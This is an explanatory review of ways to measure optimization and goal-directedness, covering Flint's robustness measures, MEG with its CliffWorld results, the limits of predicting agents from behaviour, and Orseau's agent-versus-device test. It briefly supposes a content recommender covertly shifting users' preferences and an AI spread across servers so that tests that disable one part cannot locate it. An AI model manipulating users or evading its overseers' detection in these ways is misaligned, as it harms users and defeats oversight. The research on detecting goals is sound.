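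The first and third heaters bring the room into the same temperature band from the same starting temperatures, so no score based on the improbability of that result can distinguish them. If someone opens a window and the room suddenly loses 5 degrees, only the first heater brings it back into the band. A heater on a timer, set to run for exactly as long as one particular room needs, could also bring that room into the band, but any disturbance might make it miss.

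The last row adds a deadline, an idea from *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017). It measures the smallest disturbance from which the system will not return within a set time. Flint also suggests a time limit, because any sealed system eventually runs down. How quickly a system returns is a different property from how large a disturbance it can absorb, and *Resilience of dynamical systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) sorts 22 indicators by which of the two they concern. It also separates disturbances that shift the system's state, those that act over time, and those that change its parameters. For the heater, these might be a brief draft, a window left open for hours, and a fault that halves its power.

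Another measure, *basin stability*, is the probability that the system recovers from a random disturbance. If a disturbance is equally likely to leave the room at any temperature between −10 and 40 degrees, the original heater recovers with probability 0.8 and the one that fails below 15 degrees with probability 0.5. If disturbances only leave the room between 15 and 25 degrees, both heaters always recover. Basin stability therefore depends on the choice of disturbances, much as optimization power depends on the reference distribution.

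Klinshov and colleagues show that the threshold and the probability can differ on which direction of push is more dangerous. They use a pendulum with friction and a constant driving force, which resembles models of a generator in a power grid. A hard enough push sends the pendulum from rest into endless rotation, as when a generator falls out of step with the grid. The smallest push that does this acts along the driving force when that force is weak and against it when it is strong. Basin stability doesn't reflect this change, because random pushes against the force are less likely to cause rotation at every strength they tested.

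The gap widens in systems with many dimensions. By their estimate, the chance that a random disturbance just above the threshold makes a system with N dimensions fail grows as the excess raised to the power (N − 1)/2. With 21 dimensions the power is 10, so halving the excess makes failure about a thousand times rarer. A carefully aimed disturbance of the same size can still succeed, so a system that has passed millions of random trials may be easy to defeat for someone who knows which disturbance to use.

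Both the ratio and the threshold depend on how one describes the system. One reader of Flint's definition noted that a program that keeps setting a variable to 0 scores higher the more memory the variable occupies, much as the program that printed 0 scored higher with a twenty-digit printer than with a ten-digit one. Using the threshold requires comparing different kinds of disturbance, and there may be no sensible way to compare moving a particle with speeding it up. For this reason, Altair doubts in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* that any single number captures robustness.

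Altair suggests looking at the whole spread of results instead. The proposed test uses a glider gun, a pattern in Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules) that keeps sending out small moving shapes called gliders. One would flip each cell in turn, run the game for 1,000 generations and plot how many gliders are lost because of each flip. Altair expects most flips to eliminate either nearly all of the gliders or none.

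### Balls in bowls

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere inside it is an optimizing system, as Taylor's pendulum would be, and so is a large planet that draws in smaller ones. Flint accepts these cases and treats optimization as a matter of degree. If a robot makes sure the ball reaches the bottom, the ball can also get past barriers that would otherwise stop it. But the robot also adds weaknesses, since flipping a single bit in its memory may disable it or reverse a sign so that it carries the ball to the top.

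Flint drew another measure from that last possibility, *redirectability* (he calls it retargetability). A system is redirectable if a microscopic change gives it a different target, which it then reaches just as robustly. For example, changing a few memory cells can make a robot take a vase to a different place, but generally no microscopic change makes a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean changing the genes in all its cells at once.

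Redirectability separates the heater from the ball, since turning the thermostat's dial changes the heater's target. Warming the sensor by 3 degrees also redirects the heater, and the room settles at 17 degrees instead of 20. But few people would call the heater an agent for that reason. Redirectability is also in tension with robustness, because any change that redirects a system is a disturbance that stops it from reaching its old target.

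Altair avoids the problem by separating optimization from agency and defining optimization simply as moving up an ordering of states. The amount of optimization is the rise in a system's score, in bits, as its state changes. Suppose temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees are ranked by how close they are to 20, with the whole target band tied for best. A room at 10 degrees scores 1 bit because half the range is at least as close to 20. Heating it into the band raises the score to 5.3 bits, a gain of 4.3. The calculation needs no utility function. An ordering can also represent aims that have no final state, such as traveling as fast as possible, and so don't fit Flint's target sets.

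Flint hesitated to use orderings because any sequence of states moves up some ordering. In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair addresses this problem with a simplicity test like Yudkowsky's. For optimizers with a definite location, Altair also checks whether they still succeed in other environments and whether they contain sensors, actuators and a stored criterion.

Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary by Altair's research group, uses "optimizing system" for anything that moves up an ordering, "optimizer" for a region responsible for the movement, and "agent" for a special type of optimization process. In *Defining optimization*, the group accepts that attractors are optimizers and describes agents as the more interesting class. Under this view the ball is no longer a counterexample, but agency is left undefined. One critic of Flint proposed that learning distinguishes agents, since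 an agent can steer many possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

### Finding the part that optimizes

Flint's definition applies to whole systems and does not pick out an agent within them, which he considers an advantage. He compares asking which part of a tree does the optimizing to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. When a system can sensibly be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, as with a robot and a vase, he calls it highly *dualistic*.

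Altair would look for the optimizer by changing one region at a time and rerunning the system. If changing a region ruins the result, the optimizer is probably there. But an asteroid placed in empty space might destroy everything, even though the empty space was not part of the optimizer. A well-protected optimizer is also hard to find this way. An AI that can survive the loss of any one server would show up only if the experimenter disabled several together.

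Physics makes some division unavoidable, as Daniel C explains in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025). Physical laws are reversible, so two different exact states of a sealed system can never become the same state. The system as a whole therefore cannot go from many possible exact states to a few, but a part of it can. The disorder removed from that part may leave as waste heat or go into the agent's memory as a record of the part's earlier state. An agent that already has information about the part can use it to remove disorder without creating any elsewhere. Flint's sealed chamber can reliably end up with a house in it because the target covers the lumber but not the exact motion of the air.

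### The bottle cap and the liver

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan criticized definitions of optimization that compare what happens with what would have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved at random. A cap keeps water in a bottle. If the water would otherwise have had one chance in a thousand of staying there, the cap scores about 10 bits of optimization. Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's simplicity test excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "an optimizer". His other example, his liver, is too complicated for the test to exclude in this way. He could not earn money without his liver, and almost nothing else it could do would give him a higher bank balance, but it seems wrong to say that it is optimizing that balance.

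Flint's definition handles the bottle cap easily. The starting and target configurations are both those with the water inside, so the ratio is 1 and the score is zero bits. A water molecule placed outside the bottle does not go back in. Flint responds to the liver example by saying that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system for making money, and that there is no general answer to which part is the optimizer. This seems unsatisfying, because the brain is surely more responsible for the earning than the liver is. Altair's experiment doesn't distinguish the two organs either, since destroying either one stops the income. Redirectability distinguishes them better, because a small change in the brain might make the person pursue something other than money, while changes to the liver would mostly make the person ill.

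Filan also noted that somebody who wanted to keep water in bottles designed the cap, and that evolution, which is roughly an optimization process for reproduction, produced the liver. One commenter proposed calling such things "downstream from an optimizer". Filan objected that this definition would still connect his liver to an optimizer of his income. He wanted a definition based on a system's internal algorithm, so that people could recognize an optimizer without running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

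A cap fits its bottle so well because someone designed it to, but a stone that happened to fit the neck would also keep the water in, and any measure based only on results would score them alike. Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It too would have a designer who wanted the bottle closed, but unlike an ordinary cap, it would stay on even when people tried hard to remove it.

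## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, which measures behavior, whereas improbability and robustness are properties of results. MEG is how much better than chance one can predict a system's policy by assuming that the system pursues a given utility function, perhaps imperfectly. The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance.

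### Building the measure

The worked example again uses a mouse, this time without ice. The mouse starts in the middle of a strip and sees cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability. It then steps toward the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The utility function is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The first step is to draw a *causal influence diagram*, which shows how variables affect each other and classifies them as decisions, chance events or utilities. The mouse's step is the decision. The cheese's position has an arrow to the step because the mouse can see the cheese. The position and the step both have arrows to whether the mouse gets the cheese, which determines the utility. The diagram specifies how every variable except the decision depends on its causes, but not the policy.

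The next step is to find which expected utilities are attainable. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 1, a mouse that always avoids it gets −1, and other policies can attain any value in between. The mouse in the example gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Many policies have an expected utility of 0.6. For example, a mouse might always go to cheese on the right but go to cheese on the left only 60 percent of the time. Wanting cheese doesn't explain this preference for the right. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy with the highest entropy at each attainable expected utility, so that they assume nothing else about the mouse. At 0.6, the mouse following this policy goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. The policy's entropy is 0.50 nats, compared with 0.34 for the one that favors the right.

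When there is only one decision, each of these most random policies chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β is the *rationality parameter*. If β is 0, the model acts at random. As β grows, the model picks the better action more often, and in the limit it always does. A negative β makes it prefer the worse action. In the example, the model goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is ln 2.

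The last step is to find the β that predicts the mouse best and compare it with a uniform guess. With β = ln 2, the average log probability of the mouse's actual step is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, because the model with infinite β predicts it perfectly. Written out for any number of decisions, the measure for a utility function U and a policy π is

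MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(action | observation) − ln(1 / number of possible actions) ) ]

where π_β is the model with rationality β, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E_π is the average when the system follows its own policy.

The score falls quickly as a policy becomes less reliable. A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.9 scores 0.37, and one with probability 0.6 scores only 0.02. The lopsided mouse scores 0.19, the same as the even-handed one, although its behavior is more predictable. The extra predictability comes from its preference for going right, which a model of a mouse that only wants cheese can't capture.

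An observer who doesn't know the policy can instead estimate goal-directedness by averaging over recorded runs. With few runs this estimate comes out too high, although MacDermott and colleagues describe it as unbiased. For example, a mouse that picks its direction by coin toss should score zero, but from a single trial it scores 0.69 whichever way it goes, because some value of β always predicts one step perfectly. The error shrinks with more trials.

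### The link to inverse reinforcement learning

Much of MEG's method comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, a field of AI that tries to infer a system's goals from its behavior. Brian Ziebart's version, maximum causal entropy, starts from a list of features, such as cheese eaten and steps taken, and finds the most random policy that matches the system's average on every feature. Solving for that policy also gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum of the features serves as the inferred utility function. Ziebart's method finds the best-fitting goal among such weighted sums, while MEG measures how well a goal fits and allows any utility function.

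Ziebart's formula has no separate β, so if we insert a known utility function and check how well the formula predicts behavior, the result depends on the scale of the utilities. For the mouse that chooses correctly with probability 0.8, utilities of 1 and −1 give a gain of 0.17 nats over a uniform guess. If we double them to 2 and −2, the formula predicts that the mouse will almost never make a mistake, and the gain becomes a loss of 0.13. MEG is 0.19 in both cases because β halves when the utilities double.

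### Four results about the score

Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, does not change the score. It changes the numerical value of each attainable level of expected utility but not the most random policy at that level. The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69.

The score ranges from zero to the sum of ln(number of possible actions) over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum. For example, a mouse that makes ten left-or-right turns can score at most 6.93. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. A longer task gives more opportunity to collect evidence, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

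Ties between equally good actions reduce the score. If a mouse can go in four directions and two of them lead to the cheese equally fast, even a perfectly rational model can't predict which one the mouse will take. A mouse that always takes the same one scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 instead of the maximum of ln 4 = 1.39.

A system scores zero for any utility function whose value it can't affect. Suppose we test whether the mouse's step serves the goal of rain tomorrow. Every policy has the same expected utility, so the most random policy with that utility is a coin toss, which predicts the step exactly as well as a uniform guess.

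However, a system can get a full score with only the slightest influence on the outcome. On the icy floor of the first example, a mouse that always turns right scores 0.69, although it gets the cheese only seven times in ten. If worse ice reduced its probability of reaching the side it chose to 0.501, it would still score 0.69, because a larger β would make up for the smaller difference between the two actions. At exactly 0.5, the score would drop to zero. MEG therefore measures how consistently a system chooses the better action, whether or not the choice makes much difference.

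The fourth result, the *pseudo-terminal goals* theorem, concerns goals that a system pursues as a means to something else. Suppose a decision can affect a distant target only through some intermediate variables, which screen the decision off from the target. If we allow every utility function over each, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the target. The proof gives each intermediate state a utility equal to the expected utility of the target given that state. Every policy then has the same expected utility as before, so any model of the system as pursuing the target is also a model of it as pursuing the intermediate variables. Someone looking for signs of a goal that lies a week ahead can therefore test for goal-directedness toward tomorrow's intermediate variables.

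The screening condition matters. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese, and we score it for the square it ends up on. It scores zero, because it goes left and right equally often, so no preference between squares predicts its steps. It scores 0.69 for getting the cheese. The square does not screen off whether the mouse gets the cheese, because the cheese's position affects both that and the mouse's step. If we score the mouse for its own position and the cheese's position together, the condition holds and the score is again 0.69.

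### Computing it

MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for *Markov decision processes*, which are tasks made up of repeated steps. At each step, the system observes the current state and acts, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and that action. With many steps, the most random policy has to take later steps into account. The algorithm works backward from the end. At the last step, the value of an action is its expected utility. At earlier steps, it is the expected utility now plus a smoothed maximum of the values Q available at the next step:

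(1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q)

If β is large, this is close to the value of the best next action. If β is small and positive, it also increases with the number of available actions. The model still chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value).

To find the best β, the algorithm compares the system's expected utility with the model's and changes β by the difference times a step size, raising it if the system does better and lowering it if the system does worse. For the mouse with an expected utility of 0.6, starting from β = 0 with a step size of 1, β goes from 0 to 0.6, 0.663 and 0.683, and settles at 0.693. There is only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. For a perfectly optimal policy, β grows without limit, but the score still converges.

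Often the observer doesn't know what goal the system might have. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. *Unknown-utility MEG* is the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of chosen variables. For the mouse, with only cheese or no cheese as outcomes, this adds nothing, because every function that prefers one outcome to the other gives 0.19 and the indifferent function gives zero. If a system takes instructions, the chosen variables must include the instruction, since otherwise following different instructions will look like having no goal.

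For larger problems, the algorithm represents the utility function with a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters together with β. This search may stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score. Both versions of the algorithm require running other policies in the environment, not just observing the system.

### The CliffWorld experiments

The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid with four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square farther up than its chosen move would. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

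In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, along the top row and the last column. They scored the optimal policy each time, first for the actual reward and then for the best utility function a neural network could find.

| Squares in the goal | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
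| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score halves, although all four policies are optimal. With a larger goal, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy aims at it. The unknown-utility score stays about the same because the agent keeps heading for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is narrower than the reward the designers specified, but it predicts the agent's route better.

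Two results don't fit the simple explanation. The known-utility score rises slightly again at four squares, and the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score at one square. The second result should be impossible if the network can represent the actual reward. A network of that size presumably can on a grid of forty squares, so the search probably missed the best function, which can happen because the score it finds is only a lower bound.

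The other experiment varied the agent's reliability. The agent acted at random with probability ε and optimally the rest of the time.

| Probability of a random action (ε) | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
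| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall toward zero, as they should, but the known-utility scores are surprisingly low from the start. An agent that follows the optimal policy on nine steps in ten scores only 2.4, while the optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 in the other experiment.

A likely reason is that the agent in the experiment errs equally often whatever the stakes, whereas MEG's model, which has a single β, makes fewer mistakes when they would lose more utility. Suppose a system makes two separate choices, one worth 100 units of utility and the other worth 1, and gets each right with probability 0.95. Predicting each choice with its own β would gain 0.49 nats on each. With one β for both, the model has to match the system on the high-stakes choice, which sets β at about 0.03. Its predictions for the low-stakes choice are then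 barely better than chance and gain only 0.01 nats.

CliffWorld mixes high and low stakes in the same way, because a slip beside the cliff lowers utility far more than a slip elsewhere. The neural network can learn a utility function that evens out the stakes, which would explain why the unknown-utility score is still 26.1. A system with a low known-utility score may therefore still have the goal but make errors in a pattern that doesn't fit the model.

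### Every policy maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that one can construct a utility function to fit a whole policy as well as a single record of behavior. If utility is 1 whenever a system does what its policy prescribes, then every system maximizes utility, including a robot that only twitches. Shah concluded that the theorems about consistent preferences don't show that an advanced AI will have goals. Grace (2021) argues against that conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. They disagree about which systems we should expect to exist, but the construction is a problem for measurement whoever is right, because it would give every deterministic policy a perfect score.

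MEG avoids this by letting the observer restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it depends only on whether the mouse gets cheese, a mouse that always turns left scores zero, because no preference about cheese predicts its steps. The trivial utility function that values everything equally makes every policy optimal, but it also scores zero because it predicts only that all actions are equally likely. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated utility functions instead, which would be closer to the simplicity tests of Dennett and Yudkowsky.

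With this restriction, the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. The mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 if the utility function may depend on the square where it ends up. Excluding the actions isn't always enough, because the environment may contain a record of them. If the floor is covered in flour, a utility function over the tracks can fit any fixed route. For a similar reason, MacDermott and colleagues consider it uninformative to score a language model on the text it outputs.

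The maximum score also depends on how finely we record actions. It is 0.69 nats if we record the mouse's step as left or right, and 5.89 if we record it as one of 360 compass headings. The observer may also leave out a relevant variable. If the observer omits a water bowl, for example, a mouse heading toward it may appear to be wandering. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. A high score supports attributing the goal, but a low score may only mean that the observer chose the wrong variables.

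### Nearly identical policies with different scores

MEG averages over the situations a system actually gets into, so a small difference in policy can change the score greatly. Suppose a mouse first chooses between two rooms, each with ten junctions and a crumb of cheese down one branch of every junction. In the first room the mouse would always take the branch with the cheese, and in the second it would turn at random. A policy that enters the first room scores at least 6.9 nats for eating crumbs, while a policy that differs only in entering the second room scores at most 0.69.

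Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. The score accurately describes how well the goal predicts what the mouse does, but people who want to know what the mouse is like will also care about what it would do in the other room. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also computing MEG under altered conditions. The causal method of Kenton and colleagues also considers altered conditions, though MacDermott and colleagues have other objections to it. A goal that still predicts well under those conditions is less likely to be a coincidence of one environment.

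### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a more general criticism in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that no measure of this kind can be objective, because it describes only the fit between a system and the model someone chose for it. They base this partly on variations of the mouse example.

In one variation, there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at finding it and random wandering is indistinguishable from a search. Rajcic and Søgaard first take this to show that the definition is too permissive, but concede in a footnote that MEG gives a score of zero. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. This is true, but it is not a problem if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, since no behavior in that environment provides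 any.

The case does expose a different weakness in MEG. A behavioral measure can in principle recognize that a mouse is seeking cheese even when somebody has taken the cheese away, but MEG can't, because it calculates expected utilities from the actual environment and doesn't allow for the mouse's false belief. The problem mostly disappears if the cheese is usually there.

One further variation replaces the mouse with a stone, and another replaces the cheese with a black hole. The stone can't move, so it can't affect the outcome and scores zero. A mouse near the black hole ends up inside it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the mouse's score depends on how one formalizes the situation. MEG is zero if utility depends only on whether the mouse is swallowed, but it can be positive if utility may also depend on the route. MEG gives a definite score in each case, but someone has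 to choose what utility may depend on.

When a system never reaches a goal, its failures alone don't show whether it is unable to reach the goal or isn't pursuing it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this as one reason to doubt purely behavioral evaluation, and combines behavioral tests with probes of the system's internal representations.

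Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest point is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or to stop another mouse from eating. If these goals predict the same steps, they get the same MEG, and only new situations can distinguish them. An experimenter could swap the cheese for a different kind or feed the mouse beforehand, but there will always be further distinctions to test, so the measure can never single out one exact goal.

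In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) responds to the objection that MEG merely interprets behavior by pointing out that the interpretation is explicit, since the score is relative to particular candidate goals. Clark adds that a high score shows that behavior is close to maximizing some function, but not that the function is the agent's own. This reading seems right. Two observers who agree on the environment, the variables and the class of utility functions will calculate the same score. But observers may disagree about which variables to use, and MEG provides no way to resolve that disagreement.

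The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. MacDermott and colleagues start from Dennett's view of goals, so they did not claim to find an inner essence. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful as long as people state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness may not suit settings with several agents. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and each decides partly by watching the other. If one mouse sees its rival walk away from the cheese, it must judge whether the rival is bluffing or failed to smell the cheese. A diagram in which each decision affects the other contains a loop, which causal influence diagrams don't allow. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One can still score one mouse by treating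 the other as part of the environment, but only if the other mouse's policy stays fixed, which it doesn't if that mouse learns.

MacDermott and colleagues think that looking inside a system might eventually solve some of these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard are skeptical about this too. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function, and a method that examined how the networks responded to inputs might have done better.

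### What behavior leaves open

Even an observer who knows a system's goal exactly may be unable to predict its behavior in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much can be predicted. They assume that an AI maximizes expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the training environment. They call such an AI *grounded*.

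The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment A works for 60 percent of patients and treatment B for 40 percent, so the AI picks A. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In training, 40 percent of patients had that level naturally. A worked for all of them and B for half.

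The training data don't show what would happen to the other 60 percent if a drug gave them the same blood pressure. A might work for none of them or for all of them, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. B's could likewise be from 20 to 80 percent. The AI may therefore believe that A is up to 80 points better than B, or up to 40 points worse. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match the training data exactly but recommend different treatments. In one, A works for 80 percent and B for 20, while in the other, A works for 40 percent and B for 80.

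An AI's choice can be predicted when the new situation was already common in training. Suppose 95 percent of patients had that blood pressure naturally, and A worked for 80 percent of them and B for 40 percent. A's overall rate would then be at least 76 percent and B's at most 43 percent, so a grounded AI would choose A whatever else it believed. Observing the AI in several environments also narrows the range of decisions it might make. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's past behavior does not rule out any decision if all one knows is that some part of the environment will change in an unspecified way.

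Inverse reinforcement learning has a related problem, which Levine described, in that many pairings of beliefs and preferences can explain the same behavior. MEG avoids part of this problem by using the real environment in place of the system's beliefs, which assumes that the system is grounded. Because of this assumption, a mouse deceived about the cheese gets too low a score. The assumption also doesn't help predict behavior in new environments, because both versions of the medical AI are grounded and would get the same MEG in training.

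The limits widen further if the AI's goal isn't quite the one its designers measured. Suppose the AI cares about its own notion of health, and at least 90 percent of the patients who are healthy by the official test are also healthy by the AI's notion. The AI's preference for A over B may then lie anywhere between −64 and 82 points, instead of between −40 and 80. If we don't know how the two notions are related, the range is from −100 to 100, and the AI's past choices are no help in predicting which treatment it will pick.

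## Agent or device: comparing two explanations of the same behavior

MEG measures how much better a goal predicts a system's behavior than chance does. A goal can score well on this measure and still be a worse explanation than a simple rule, like the Portia spider's rule about horizontal lines. Orseau and colleagues instead compare the goal with a rival description of the same behavior and calculate how probable each one is.

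### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

The rival description treats the system as a *device*, a rule that gives the probability of each action directly from what the system has observed and done so far. The other treats it as an agent that has a utility function and usually picks the best action for it. The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal to assume, so each description is a *mixture*, a weighted average over many candidates:

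M_device = Σ w_d × P(actions | observations, rule d)

M_agent = Σ w_u × P(actions | observations, goal u)

The weights are prior probabilities. If the two descriptions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

To allow for errors, Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions with probability ε. Unlike MEG's model, this one errs equally often whatever the stakes. The observer averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose each of T steps has exactly one best action out of A, and the system takes it n times. The average is then

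P(actions | goal u) = 1 / [ (T + 1) × C(T, n) × (A − 1)^(T − n) ]

where C(T, n) is the number of ways to choose n steps out of T. If a system has four possible moves and makes the best one ten times in a row, the goal gives this behavior a probability of 1/11. A uniform guess gives it less than one in a million. With one mistake in the ten steps, the probability under the goal falls to 1/330.

With only two actions, the formula gives consistent failure the same probability as consistent success. A mouse that steps away from the cheese ten times in a row also gets 1/11, much as it gets a full MEG score through a negative β. With four moves, the two probabilities differ because a system that avoids the best move still has three others to choose from.

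### Six trials in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. The devices react only to which of six kinds of square is ahead of them and which of four moves they made last. That makes 24 contexts, and about 280 trillion ways to assign one move to each. In each context, the device mixture predicts a move with probability (times the system has made that move in that context + 1) / (visits to that context + 4). It therefore starts by giving every move equal probability and learns any regular habit.

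The experimenters chose the routes themselves. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each route, which is its total surprise in nats, so a lower number means a better explanation. The odds in the last column are calculated from the difference between the two numbers.

| Behavior | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, 290 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 940 to 1 |
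| Taking a detour to a distant balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device, 110 billion to 1 |
| Switching goals (with a switching prior) | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 12 to 1 |

For the straight route, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats. Since e^6.85 is about 940, the probability that the system is an agent is 940/941, or 0.999. For wall-following, Orseau and colleagues report a value that would imply odds of only about 30 million to 1, which doesn't match their own likelihoods, but the system is far more likely to be a device either way.

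A system that runs in circles through four squares is in each of four contexts about six times. Six identical moves in one context add 4.43 nats to the score, so four contexts add 17.7, close to the 18.01 in the table. A uniform guess would score 34.7 nats over the 25 steps, so the balloon goals explain the circling slightly worse than a uniform guess does.

On the detour, the system took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. The agent mixture still predicts the route better than the device mixture does, and better than a uniform guess, which has a log loss of 91.5 nats. A goal can therefore explain even a rather inefficient route.

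The method has to favor one of its two explanations even when neither explains the system, as with the random moves. Uniform guessing has a log loss of 138.6 nats over the 100 steps, lower than that of either mixture. If it were added as a third explanation with equal prior probability, it would get about 95 percent of the posterior. We can therefore learn little about this system from the odds of 12 to 1 for a device.

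### How the verdict depends on the candidates

In the fifth trial, the system heads for one balloon, then changes course and goes to another. An agent with one fixed goal would have to make many mistakes to take this route, so the agent mixture scores 92.14 nats, far worse than the device mixture's 64.49. Orseau and colleagues then allow the goal to change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, which improves the agent mixture's score to 30.30. When the observer includes agents whose goals can change, the odds for the same route therefore shift from about a trillion to 1 in favor of a device to 700 trillion to 1 in favor of an agent.

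The wall-follower might also have scored differently if the observer had considered other goals and devices. Its behavior looks aimed at avoiding walls or patrolling the edge of the room, but the agent mixture includes only balloon goals. The devices are limited too, since none of them takes its position on the grid as input. A device with a map that assigned a move to every square could go straight to a balloon, although the observer would have to learn many more entries. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the candidates and call their definition of agency relative.

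An observer could avoid choosing which rules and goals to consider by including every one that a computer can represent and giving simpler ones more weight, but this limits how strongly behavior can favor the agent explanation over the device explanation. Under Solomonoff's *universal prior*, a description that takes ℓ bits to write as a program has weight 2^−ℓ. A planner is a program that takes a goal and works out the best action. If a goal takes 100 bits and a planner with a model of the environment takes 1,000, the rule "run this planner on this goal" is a device of about 1,100 bits. The device mixture therefore never falls more than about 1,000 bits behind the agent mixture, however long the observer watches, and this limit depends on the length of the planner, not on the system being observed.

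The translation also works in the other direction, since Shah's construction turns any deterministic rule into the goal of following that rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a simplicity prior does not exclude such goals. Any planner and goal that together produce a policy also specify it, so their combined description can't be much shorter than the policy's. A goal copied from the policy has a description only slightly longer than the policy's, so it is always among the shortest candidates.

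Counting computing time distinguishes the two descriptions again. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies a *speed prior*, which divides each program's weight by its running time. A program that takes a million times as long receives a penalty of about 20 bits. The penalty now applies to the search done by a device that contains a planner. Checking every sequence of twenty moves, with four options per move, involves about a trillion sequences and adds a penalty of 40 bits.

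The agent description isn't penalized for planning, because the observer does the planning for it. Orseau and colleagues note that almost everything may then look like an agent, and they suggest doubling the penalty on goals, to 2^−2ℓ. Suppose a simple reflex takes 300 bits to write as a device, plus 10 bits for its running time. The same reflex copied into a goal takes just over 300 bits, slightly less than the device's 310, but the correction raises this to over 600. A real 100-bit goal rises only to 200 bits, still far below the 1,140 for a device that contains a planner. The correction works in this example, but the theory doesn't require a factor of exactly two.

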